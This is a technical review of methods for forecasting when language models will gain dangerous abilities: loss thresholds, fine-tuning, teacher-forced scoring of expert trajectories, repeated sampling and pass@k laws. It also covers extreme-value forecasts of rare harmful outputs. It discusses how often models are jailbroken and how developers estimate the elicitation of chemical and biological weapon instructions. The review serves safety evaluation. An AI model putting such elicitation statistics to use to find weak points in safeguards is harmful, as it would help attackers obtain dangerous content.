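The breakthrough tasks are the closest analogue to a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports loss thresholds that offer one way to think about these tasks. With training text, tokenisation and architecture held fixed, the study found that models with the same pre-training loss performed equally well on downstream tasks, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data. The paper therefore proposes to redefine emergent abilities as those that appear only in models with lower loss and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

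Loss falls so regularly with compute that a developer who knew the loss threshold for a task could work out how much compute it takes to reach it and when a training run of that size is due. But researchers locate a threshold by finding models on both sides of it, so for a task that no model can do, they know only that the threshold is below the lowest loss so far.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to address this problem with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. The study found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. For example, an ability might first appear in models with a loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.3 after 1,000, and 2.2 after 100. A forecaster could then expect the ability to appear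 without fine-tuning at a loss somewhat below 2.2, even if no model had reached that loss yet.

Fine-tuning a small model on a hazardous task has two drawbacks. It requires worked examples, which may not exist for something like a novel attack on a large network, and if it succeeds, the researcher has built a small model with the dangerous skill. However, an attacker with access to a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, so the date that matters may be when a fine-tuned model first succeeds, even if the original model still fails.

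Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into successes and failures, which also makes any threshold less clear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this split remains when accuracy is replaced with a continuous loss, and that it can appear at scales well below the one where most runs succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness within single training runs. Using Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size, it linked the sudden gains to when a model learns the attention patterns that the task requires.

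If 10% of training runs at some small model size learn a task, a researcher who trains ten models instead of one raises the chance of seeing at least one success from 10% to about 65%. A single success shows that models of that size can learn the task. Training ten models is practical at 400 million parameters, but not at the scale of a leading commercial model.

### When equal loss means equal ability

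In later work with colleagues at Meta, Lourie and Cho are more hopeful about predicting loss, though not about forecasting models' abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that many small-scale studies went wrong because they did not tune their models properly. Small models proved very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step). When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not recover a scaling law for loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. It held for models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

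Even these well-tuned laws became unreliable far from the data. Fits of the same law to separate samples of training runs agreed closely near the tested model sizes but diverged farther away. They differed mostly in their estimates of E, the loss that remains for an infinitely large model. In the OLMo ladder's formulas for MMLU, E is 0.45, which implies that no amount of scaling on that data would take accuracy above about 77%. The ceiling would be 84% if E were 0.35 and 69% if it were 0.55. Results from small models provide little evidence about which value is right.

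Drawing on 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the 2026 paper also claims that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenisation. Lourie and colleagues tested this for two competing designs of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. When they plotted accuracy on several easy benchmarks against loss, both designs fell on the same curve.

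Changing the training data breaks this relationship. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics learned to solve programming and mathematics problems, while models trained only on the C4 web collection stayed at chance on them. Loss on web text would not have shown this difference.

Someone improving a model on fixed data can compare designs by how much compute they need to reach a given loss. The design that needs less will gain whatever capabilities come with that loss sooner, and this holds, according to the 2026 paper, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". A safety forecaster, however, needs to know in advance what those capabilities are. New generations of models also differ in their training data and are trained further after pre-training. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and similar steps can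 change benchmark accuracy in ways that their laws do not cover. A loss threshold found in one company's model is therefore a poor guide to another's.

### From choosing an answer to producing one

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, whereas real attacks don't come with a list of options. In one respect that should make forecasting easier, because the fluctuations that Schaeffer and colleagues identified come from competition between a few fixed options. A program that a model writes either works or fails, and no particular wrong program has to be less probable than a right one.

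Krajewski and colleagues included several benchmarks on which the model writes its own answer. Their direct law predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage points on HumanEval, which contains short programming problems, and to within 6 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. On LBPP, another programming benchmark, the error was only 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this amounted to 13% of the true value. These results are respectable for tasks where the model has to produce the answer, but the problems are short and require a single response, and the largest model was only a few times beyond the fitted range.

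The fits also excluded any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such results were too noisy. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation became reliable only above an amount of compute that varied by task. If every model scored zero on a hazardous task, there would be nothing to fit. One remedy is to measure success rates far below 5%. OpenAI did something similar when it used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems.

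Another option is to compute the log-likelihood a model assigns to a correct solution that somebody else has written. This is harder to interpret than it is for multiple choice, because an open-ended task usually has many correct solutions. Suppose one model can write a million different working programs for a problem, each with a probability of 4 in 10 million. It succeeds 40% of the time, and the log-likelihood of any one of those programs is −14.7. A second model can write only a thousand working programs, each with a probability of 2 in 10,000. It succeeds only 20% of the time, but if the reference solution is one of its thousand, it gets the better score, with a log-likelihood of −8.5.

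## Scoring models on expert solutions they did not write

The total log-likelihood of one reference solution is a crude summary of a model's probabilities because it counts every token equally and ignores how the model spread probability over the tokens the expert did not choose. Two 2026 studies tested whether a better summary can predict how well a model would do on a task without the model attempting it.

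### How the scoring works

The evaluator takes an expert trajectory, a solution recorded from a person or a strong model, and runs it through the model under test. At each position, she records the probability the model assigns to the expert's next token, then continues from that token even if the model would have chosen another. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For an agent, the trajectory is a list of actions and their results, and each action's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

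The model takes no actions during scoring, so an evaluator could score it on a network intrusion without giving it a network to attack. The method is also fast. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, computing the scores took less than five minutes per evaluation, while generating one set of answers to 100 problems took about two hours.

With teacher forcing, the model gets a score for the later steps even if it would have made a serious mistake early on. Suppose a solution contains 20 crucial decisions, and one model has a 0.3 probability of making each one correctly while the next model has a 0.6 probability. The chance of getting all 20 right rises from about 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 27,000, so both models would almost certainly score zero in a normal test. But the average log-likelihood per decision improves from −1.2 to −0.5.

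The proxy-metrics study found such a signal in very weak models. The goal was to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models, as measured by ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers took models trained on each dataset, some with as few as 4 million parameters, and scored them on solutions written by a much larger model. These scores ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that result.

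### Which tokens to count

Average loss over an expert's solution did not predict accuracy well for stronger models. The same study compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. Three AI models wrote the expert solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, average loss on these solutions had a rank correlation of 0.27 with accuracy (counting lower loss as better), compared with 0.52 for loss on ordinary web text.

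The researchers therefore computed 80 metrics by combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting tokens. Some measures record whether the expert's token was among the model's top one, two, three or five predictions. Others record how widely the model spread its probability, or how much it assigned to an incorrect top prediction. The researchers varied how much each token counts because nearly every model can predict punctuation and common words.

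When the researchers had to choose a single metric, they most often ended up with the share of correct top guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens. For example, suppose a ten-token line has eight common tokens and two rare ones, a variable name and a key number. A model that gets only the eight common tokens right and a model that gets six common tokens and both rare ones right are each 80% accurate. If common tokens have a weight of 0.1 and rare ones a weight of 1, the first model scores 29% and the second 93%. These weights are exaggerated for illustration; the study used one minus the token's frequency.

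No single metric worked well everywhere, so they also trained formulas that combine several. They fitted each formula to known scores on four benchmarks, using 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two. Over many repetitions, the best formulas reached a mean rank correlation of 0.81. A single metric chosen the same way reached 0.54, and loss on generic web text reached 0.36.

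The 0.81 correlation is evidence that a formula learned on some reasoning tasks carries over to others. It is weaker evidence about new models, because most of the ranked models had also helped to fit the formula. When the researchers fitted the formula to scores from only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70. The experiment also tested only ranking, the easiest kind of prediction.

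The study tested forecasting on a single training run, that of OLMo-3-7B. The researchers fitted curves relating accuracy to one of their metrics over the first 80,000 training steps, then used them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error across ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on generic loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. However, their metric had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its prediction was 7 points off, while the prediction based on compute was almost exact.

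A curve from metric to accuracy can forecast accuracy only if the forecaster can also predict the metric. The researchers tested predictions of the metric separately on the six reasoning benchmarks, over about a fourfold range of compute, and the average error was 3% of the metric's range. They did not forecast accuracy on those harder problems.

### Why the pattern works where the average fails

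Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) applied teacher forcing to agents in *Agent Behavior Maps*. They scored 100 openly available models on 500 recorded trajectories, totaling 10,388 steps, from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it away. Two of the 100 models had produced the recordings. They then ran every model on 50 different household tasks and tried to predict each model's success rate from the results of the other 99.

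Predictions based on a model's average log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.20 with actual success, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on parameter count. The researchers then subtracted each model's average from its score on every action, which left a profile of the actions that scored above or below that average. They predicted a model's success rate by averaging the rates of the models with the most similar profiles. This gave a correlation of 0.88 and a typical error of 9 percentage points.

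An average can hide important details. In this invented example, the task is to put a clean mug on a shelf, and the table gives the log-likelihood of each recorded action.

| Model | Go to the counter | Pick up the mug | Wash the mug | Put it on the shelf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

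Models A and B have the same average, but B gives washing the mug a probability of only 3%, so it will probably put a dirty mug on the shelf. Model C has the worst average because it spreads its probability over equally good alternatives, such as picking up a different mug. Relative to their own averages, C and A have identical profiles, so if A usually succeeds, the profile method predicts that C will too.

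The likelihoods alone don't show that washing is essential. The method works because other models with profiles like B's have low success rates, so it needs results from both models that succeed and models that fail. If all 99 other models scored zero on a task, it would predict zero for the hundredth, however capable that model was. Because the method averages the results of similar models, its prediction also can't exceed the best of those results. The 0.88 therefore reflects how well the method estimates success rates, not how well it extrapolates to stronger models.

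The household recordings were also less informative about other kinds of task. Fujikawa and colleagues used the same profiles to predict success in three other environments, again using the other 99 models' results in each. The profiles predicted success better than model size did on BFCL, a test of using software tools (0.69 against 0.48), and slightly better on TextWorld, a set of text adventures (0.76 against 0.71). On MiniWoB++, which involves operating web pages, they reached only 0.28, against 0.64 for size. Fitting the profiles differently raised their figure to 0.56. Harmless recordings may likewise be too different from hacking tasks to predict hacking ability.

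### When the model would have gone another way

Agent tasks, like programming problems, often have more than one correct solution. Fujikawa and colleagues compared how 11 models handled one household task. All 11 succeeded, but some took a short route and others a longer one. Scoring them against a recording of the short route would make the models that took a longer one look worse than they are. The problem could be greater for network intrusions, because networks often have several ways in. Recordings from several experts would help, but a model could still find a route that none of them took.

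Even a model that starts by following an expert's solution may soon depart from it. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly one model departs from another's recorded run. Two small Qwen3 models worked on software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it was 30% of the way through a run and let the other model continue from the same history. Its first command differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases, and on average it followed only 3% to 8% of the remaining recording before departing from it. Some of this was random variation, since even when the original model continued its own run, its first command differed 35% of the time for the smaller model and 6% for the larger.

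These figures overstate the practical difference, because Gonuguntla counted any change in a command's text, even if the effect was the same. The two models also solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the results may not hold for competent agents. But the figures suggest that an expert's recording soon stops matching the situations another model would face. Every step in a clean recording also follows a correct history, so the model gets credit for step 40 even if it could never have reached it. This is somewhat like giving an agent expert help during a run.

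To check how much this mismatch matters, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models on the same household tasks, had every model score every trajectory, and calculated how much each pair of models differed in the trajectories they produced. Estimates from a shared set of recordings put the 28 pairs in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but they were typically 7.5 times the measured differences. Adding more recordings did not close the gap. In their mathematical analysis, the possible error from mismatched histories grows with task length. Fixed recordings can therefore order models well enough but badly misestimate the size of the differences between them, which a forecaster needs to predict when a capability will appear.

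### What further training changes

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after such training. The tests were programming problems that allow several attempts and a game about crossing a frozen lake. Given the same history, the trained model chose a better action than the original in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the previous step, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Starting from such mistakes, the trained model solved 39% of the programming problems, compared with 23% for the original.

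The gain was therefore mostly in recovering from errors, and a clean expert trajectory contains few errors to recover from. A score based on such a trajectory could stay flat while success on whole tasks rose. Zhu and colleagues judged actions by their quality, not by how closely they matched an expert's, so they did not test this directly. But as training on the programming problems progressed, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.10.

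Their analysis of likelihoods on command-line tasks shows a similar contrast. The original model assigned the trained model's actions an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, only somewhat higher than the 10.3 it assigned its own. Over a complete successful run by the trained model, however, the trained model's log-likelihood was about 228 higher than the original's. The comparison is imperfect because the total for the run includes the model's written reasoning, while the action scores do not.

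The method can still work after further training. The proxy-metrics study followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning version of OLMo, through post-training, and the chosen metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy on five benchmarks. Those problems require a single response, so they don't test situations where a mistake changes what the model has to do next. For agents, evaluators could try trajectories in which the expert makes and fixes mistakes, or insert mistakes as Zhu and colleagues did.

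Generic loss may be even less sensitive to such training, but the evidence is indirect. It did a poor job of ranking the 18 reasoning models, which had gone through six kinds of post-training. But the models also came from different base models, so the result does not isolate the effect of post-training.

### Scoring a task that every model fails

None of these four studies applied the method to a dangerous-capability test, and the proxy-metrics researchers say they have not tried agent tasks. The most promising approach would be to transfer a formula between tasks, as they did. An evaluator could fit the formula's weights on hacking exercises that some models pass and others fail, then use them to score models on a recording of a full intrusion. This would rank models that all score zero on the intrusion itself. But nobody could check the ranking until some of them succeeded, and it would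 not show what score a model needs to succeed.

Some choices that worked for reasoning problems would also need to change. The proxy-metrics study used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which gave better results than using the whole text. In an intrusion lasting hundreds of turns, the last 1,000 tokens might cover little more than copying a file after the hard part was done.

Another obstacle is that teacher forcing requires the probabilities a model gives to a text supplied by the evaluator, and some companies' interfaces do not return them. Fujikawa and colleagues could therefore include only models with openly available parameters. A company can score its own closed models this way, but an outside evaluator would need the company's cooperation.

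The expert recordings may be the hardest part to obtain. AI models produced all of them in both scoring studies, but people would have to produce them for a task that no model can complete. The proxy-metrics researchers expect that specialists working with AI could write good solutions in fields such as drug discovery, but they did not test human solutions. A detailed recording of a successful attack would also be instructions for carrying it out, so few people could safely have access to it. Published solutions to hacking exercises are easier to find, but a model may have seen them in training, so a high likelihood could reflect memory rather than skill.

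## Measuring very low success rates by repeated sampling

Repeated sampling measures success directly, whereas a model's score on an expert's solution does not show how high that score must be before the model succeeds. A model that solves no problems when it gets one try at each may still solve some once in ten thousand tries. If evaluators can measure such rates in weak models, they can try to extrapolate them to stronger ones.

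### Sampling until an answer passes

In Hu and colleagues' procedure, PassUntil, a program generates answers and checks each one until r have passed. If that takes K tries, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With r = 2, for example, a model whose second correct answer comes on try 40,000 has an estimated pass rate of 0.005%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 to save computing time, and stopped sampling a question after 100,000 tries (10,000 on the programming benchmark HumanEval).

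If testers sample until they have r successes and this takes K attempts, r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate. This is the rate that makes the observed result most probable. It tends to be too high when r is small, because an early success raises the estimate more than a late one lowers it. If the true rate is 0.1%, estimates will average about 0.7% when testers stop at the first success and about 0.2% when they stop at the second. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias when r is at least 2. The rates that Hu and colleagues list for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they drew answers in large batches and so avoided most of this bias.

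PassUntil is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides any small improvement. Guessing can also be a problem on other tests. In Emoji Movie, where models name a film from a plot told in emojis, an answer passed if it contained the title. When the title was a common word such as "it", small models passed by accident about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 films for this reason. An evaluator who finds one success in 100,000 tries should check how the model succeeded before treating the success as a sign of skill.

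### From token loss to a law for pass rates

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues derived a formula from the way loss falls with model size. Assume that one correct answer is much more probable than all the others, so the pass rate is roughly the product of that answer's token probabilities. Assume also that the loss on token i is cᵢN⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters and the exponent a is the same for every token. Each token then has probability exp(−cᵢN⁻ᵃ). Multiplying the probabilities adds up the exponents, which gives

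pass rate = exp(−c × N⁻ᵃ)

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − a × log N

A forecaster can measure the pass rates of several small models, plot them this way, and extend the line. The formula's assumptions are strong, since many tasks have more than one correct answer and some tokens may improve faster than others. It is therefore best treated as a plausible curve that has to be checked by experiment.

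### The forecast for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models in seven sizes, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They either fitted one curve to a benchmark's average pass rate or fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the predictions.

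| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (9% too high) | 0.05987 (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (21% too high) | 0.04402 (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (9% too high) | 0.00352 (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (9% too low) | 0.003112 (19% too high) |

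Plotting a separate curve for each problem helps because problems become solvable at different model sizes. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. An ordinary test with one answer per model would almost certainly have recorded six failures on the harder problem.

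The harder problem also shows how unreliable such measurements are. The law, when fitted to the 0.06% and 0.19% rates, predicts about 0.45% for the next model, little more than half the true rate. But the 0.06% rate apparently comes from one success in 1,600 tries, so the error could be noise. When a problem had too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues estimated its pass rate from the model's loss on a reference answer.

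The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of the four results in the last column, and it is probably partly luck, because chance variation in the measured pass rate is likely to be larger. More importantly, every pass rate in the table is below 6%, and the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit (and about 2.5 times the training compute). The experiment is good evidence that tiny pass rates in small models are regular enough for a short forecast, but it did not test whether the same line continues up to a 50% pass rate.

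### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model has to infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster and faster relative to the law, which they call accelerated emergence. They could not classify the other three because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. But if the curves do bend upward, a forecaster who extends a straight line from weak models will predict success later than it occurs.

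An obvious suspect is the number of steps, since whole-task success rises steeply when every step has to go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot be the cause if each step follows the law. The steps' success rates multiply, so their terms add up:

−log(whole-task pass rate) = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

As N grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, leaving mostly the steps that improve slowly. Growth therefore slows relative to the law, unless all the exponents are equal, in which case it follows the law exactly.

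Suppose a task has two steps, which contribute 8N⁻¹ and 2N^(−0.25) to the negative natural log of the pass rate, where N is model size as a multiple of today's. The pass rate is 0.005% today and 15% for a model ten times as large. A forecaster who extended a straight line through those two points, on a log-log plot of the negative log pass rate against N, would predict 69% at a hundred times today's size, but the true figure would be 49%. The pass rate still rises steeply from almost nothing under this law, but less steeply than the forecaster's line predicts.

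Agents that can retry a failed step do not meet the theorem's conditions. If each step gets one independent retry, the exponent for that step rises from about a towards 2a as the step becomes reliable. Success on a long agent task could then improve faster than the law predicts, even though single tries at every step follow it.

Hu and colleagues prefer a different explanation for their five tasks. A model may contain several internal mechanisms ("circuits") that can each solve the problem, and the best one determines the pass rate. Suppose the negative natural log of the pass rate is 8N^(−0.1) for one mechanism and 40N^(−0.6) for another, where N is model size relative to today's. The first mechanism is better in models up to ten times today's size, and extrapolating from it gives a pass rate of 0.6% at a hundred times today's size. But at that size the second mechanism succeeds 8% of the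 time, and it could not have been detected from the smaller models' pass rates.

A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than the plain law did. This is weak support, because the curve has more adjustable parameters and the researchers describe their check as superficial. They did not look for the mechanisms inside the models, and they fitted the curves afterwards without using them to predict a larger model's results.

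### From one in 100,000 to one in two

Even when the law holds exactly, a long extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent, a. Suppose a model completes a task once in 100,000 tries. Its −log(pass rate) is 11.51, which is 16.6 times the value of 0.69 for a 50% pass rate. Reaching a 50% pass rate therefore takes a model 16.6^(1/a) times as large.

| Exponent a | Pass rate after a 1.6-fold increase in size | Size increase for 50% success on one try | Size increase for 50% success within 1,000 tries |
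|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.009% | 515 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.50 | 0.011% | 276 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.55 | 0.014% | about 165 times | 2.3 times |

After a 1.6-fold step, the three exponents give such similar pass rates that testers would need hundreds of thousands of tries to tell them apart. But the model sizes they predict for 50% success differ by a factor of three. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. If we also assume, for illustration, that developers quadruple their training compute every year, models would reach 50% success in 7.4 to 9 years, depending on the exponent.

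The number of tries matters far more. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent tries has an even chance of at least one success when the pass rate is 0.07%. On the same assumptions, the pass rate will reach that level in 1.2 to 1.5 years. This shorter forecast is more urgent, and it is also more reliable because it stays closer to the measured range.

OpenAI attempted a much longer extrapolation for GPT-4. Before training finished, it predicted the model's pass rate on HumanEval problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate) across problems. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of influence. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 10,000 tries, its ordinary average pass rate is 25%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a pass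 rate gives 0.7%.

This average is also undefined if any model never solves one of the problems, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report shows in detail, and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. According to the report, very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate", so its thousandfold extrapolation covers only problems that small models could occasionally solve.

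*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how far ahead in compute such forecasts remain reliable. The researchers used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They predicted the pass rates of the highest-compute model from models with progressively less compute. For one or 100 tries per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10% of −log(pass rate), so a true rate of 5% might be predicted as anything from 3.7% to 6.7%. For 10,000 tries, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30.

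The formula includes a constant for error that no amount of compute removes. For single attempts on GSM8K, the constant was about 2, which implies that no Pythia model, however large, would score above about 14%. The formula may describe Pythia well enough, but later models with different training data score far above 14%, so a forecaster who applied that limit to language models in general would have been badly wrong.

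Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted pass rates from the likelihood a model gives to a reference solution. On GSM8K, the fitted parameters barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the exponent was stable over only a roughly 100-fold range of compute. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

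### What happens when one model tries many times

Forecasters can also extrapolate pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, as k increases and the model stays the same. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that this share kept rising over four orders of magnitude of k. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one try each and 56% with 250 tries. The best single-try result at the time was 43%.

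If every bug had a 15.9% pass rate, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them, so the pass rates must differ widely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that these differences explain the shape of the curve. Brown and colleagues had found that −log(share solved) often falls as a power law, k^(−b), where k is the number of tries. But the chance of failing k times on a single problem with pass rate p is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law.

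The average falls slowly because a few very hard problems remain unsolved long after the rest. For example, if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average share of problems still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100. If every problem had a 50% pass rate, 0.1% would remain unsolved after 10 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of problems with pass rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0.

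The theory also explains an exception in experiments that repeatedly tried to jailbreak models (get them to answer harmful requests they should refuse). Most models followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B was jailbroken faster because none of the prompts was very hard to jailbreak it with. Each of the 159 prompts worked at least once within the permitted number of tries.

A smooth pass@k curve describes a collection of problems. A forecaster can use it to estimate how many of 200 hacking exercises a model will solve in 1,000 tries each, but a particular intrusion has its own pass rate, which may be far lower than the rates for most of the exercises.

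Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, sought to make these forecasts work with fewer attempts. The usual method is to estimate pass@k for small k and extend a straight line through the estimates on logarithmic axes. These estimates all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and they differ in precision. The method often produced impossible forecasts above 100%.

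They instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the pass rates of the problems. They gave each new try to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because the hard problems determine pass@k at large k. Using up to about 100 tries per problem on average, they predicted pass@k for up to 1,000 tries on sets of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods. They could not check pass rates below 1 in 10,000, the limit of their data.

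Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a pass rate above zero, which implies that enough tries will solve any problem. When nobody has seen a model complete a hazardous task, the most important question is whether it can, and using this method would mean assuming that it can. They also assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success, which excludes agents that learn from failed attempts. An intruder could do much better than the formula predicts if it keeps notes on what went wrong, or worse if its first attempt alerts the defenders.

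### Forecasting the worst response to many queries

Developers face a related problem when they release a model, because a harmful response that never occurred in a thousand test queries may appear among a million real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then ask how high the largest elicitation probability will be with more queries.

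Their method uses the same double logarithm as PassUntil, but plots it against the number of queries instead of model size. Suppose the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −log(probability) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If each further tenfold increase in queries has the same effect, the highest probability will be 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest-risk queries in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

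Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

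Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from token probabilities. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked them for a key ingredient. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory in a similar way but estimates each query's risk with less compute. The study used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%. If 99.9% of queries fall below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

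These forecasts concern a model that already exists. To forecast its successor, a developer would also have to know how the elicitation probabilities change between models, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, while real attackers change their approach after seeing how a model responds. A version for agents might treat different attack plans as the queries and predict the success rate of the best plan in a large set, but this would require running every plan many times.

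### The price of a rare success

Making 100,000 tries is affordable for short programs but usually not for agents. Suppose one run on a practice network takes four hours and costs $50. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, getting a single success would, on average, cost $5 million and take 400,000 hours of running time. A single success is also a poor basis for a forecast. Even ten successes leave a standard error of about a third of the estimated rate, and testers need about 100 to reduce it to a tenth.

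Repeated sampling also requires checking every run. Unit tests can do this for programs, and a practice network can hold a secret file that an agent reaches only by completing the intrusion, but no such automatic check exists for a laboratory procedure that makes a pathogen. An automatic check must also wrongly pass fewer runs than the model completes. If a checker wrongly passes one failed run in 10,000 and the true pass rate is one in 100,000, about ten of every eleven recorded successes are false.

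Evaluators of agents often have only a few runs, all of them failures. An agent that fails ten runs out of ten can still have a pass rate above zero. If its pass rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%, so the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is about 26%. For n runs without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

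| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

If a model's true success rate were at the upper bound for zero successes in ten runs, an attacker who made ten tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated scores of zero can also hide rapid progress. If three successive models have pass rates of 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, there is about a 35% chance that all three will score zero out of ten, despite a ten-thousandfold improvement. Scoring the stages of each run separately can provide more information from the same failed runs.

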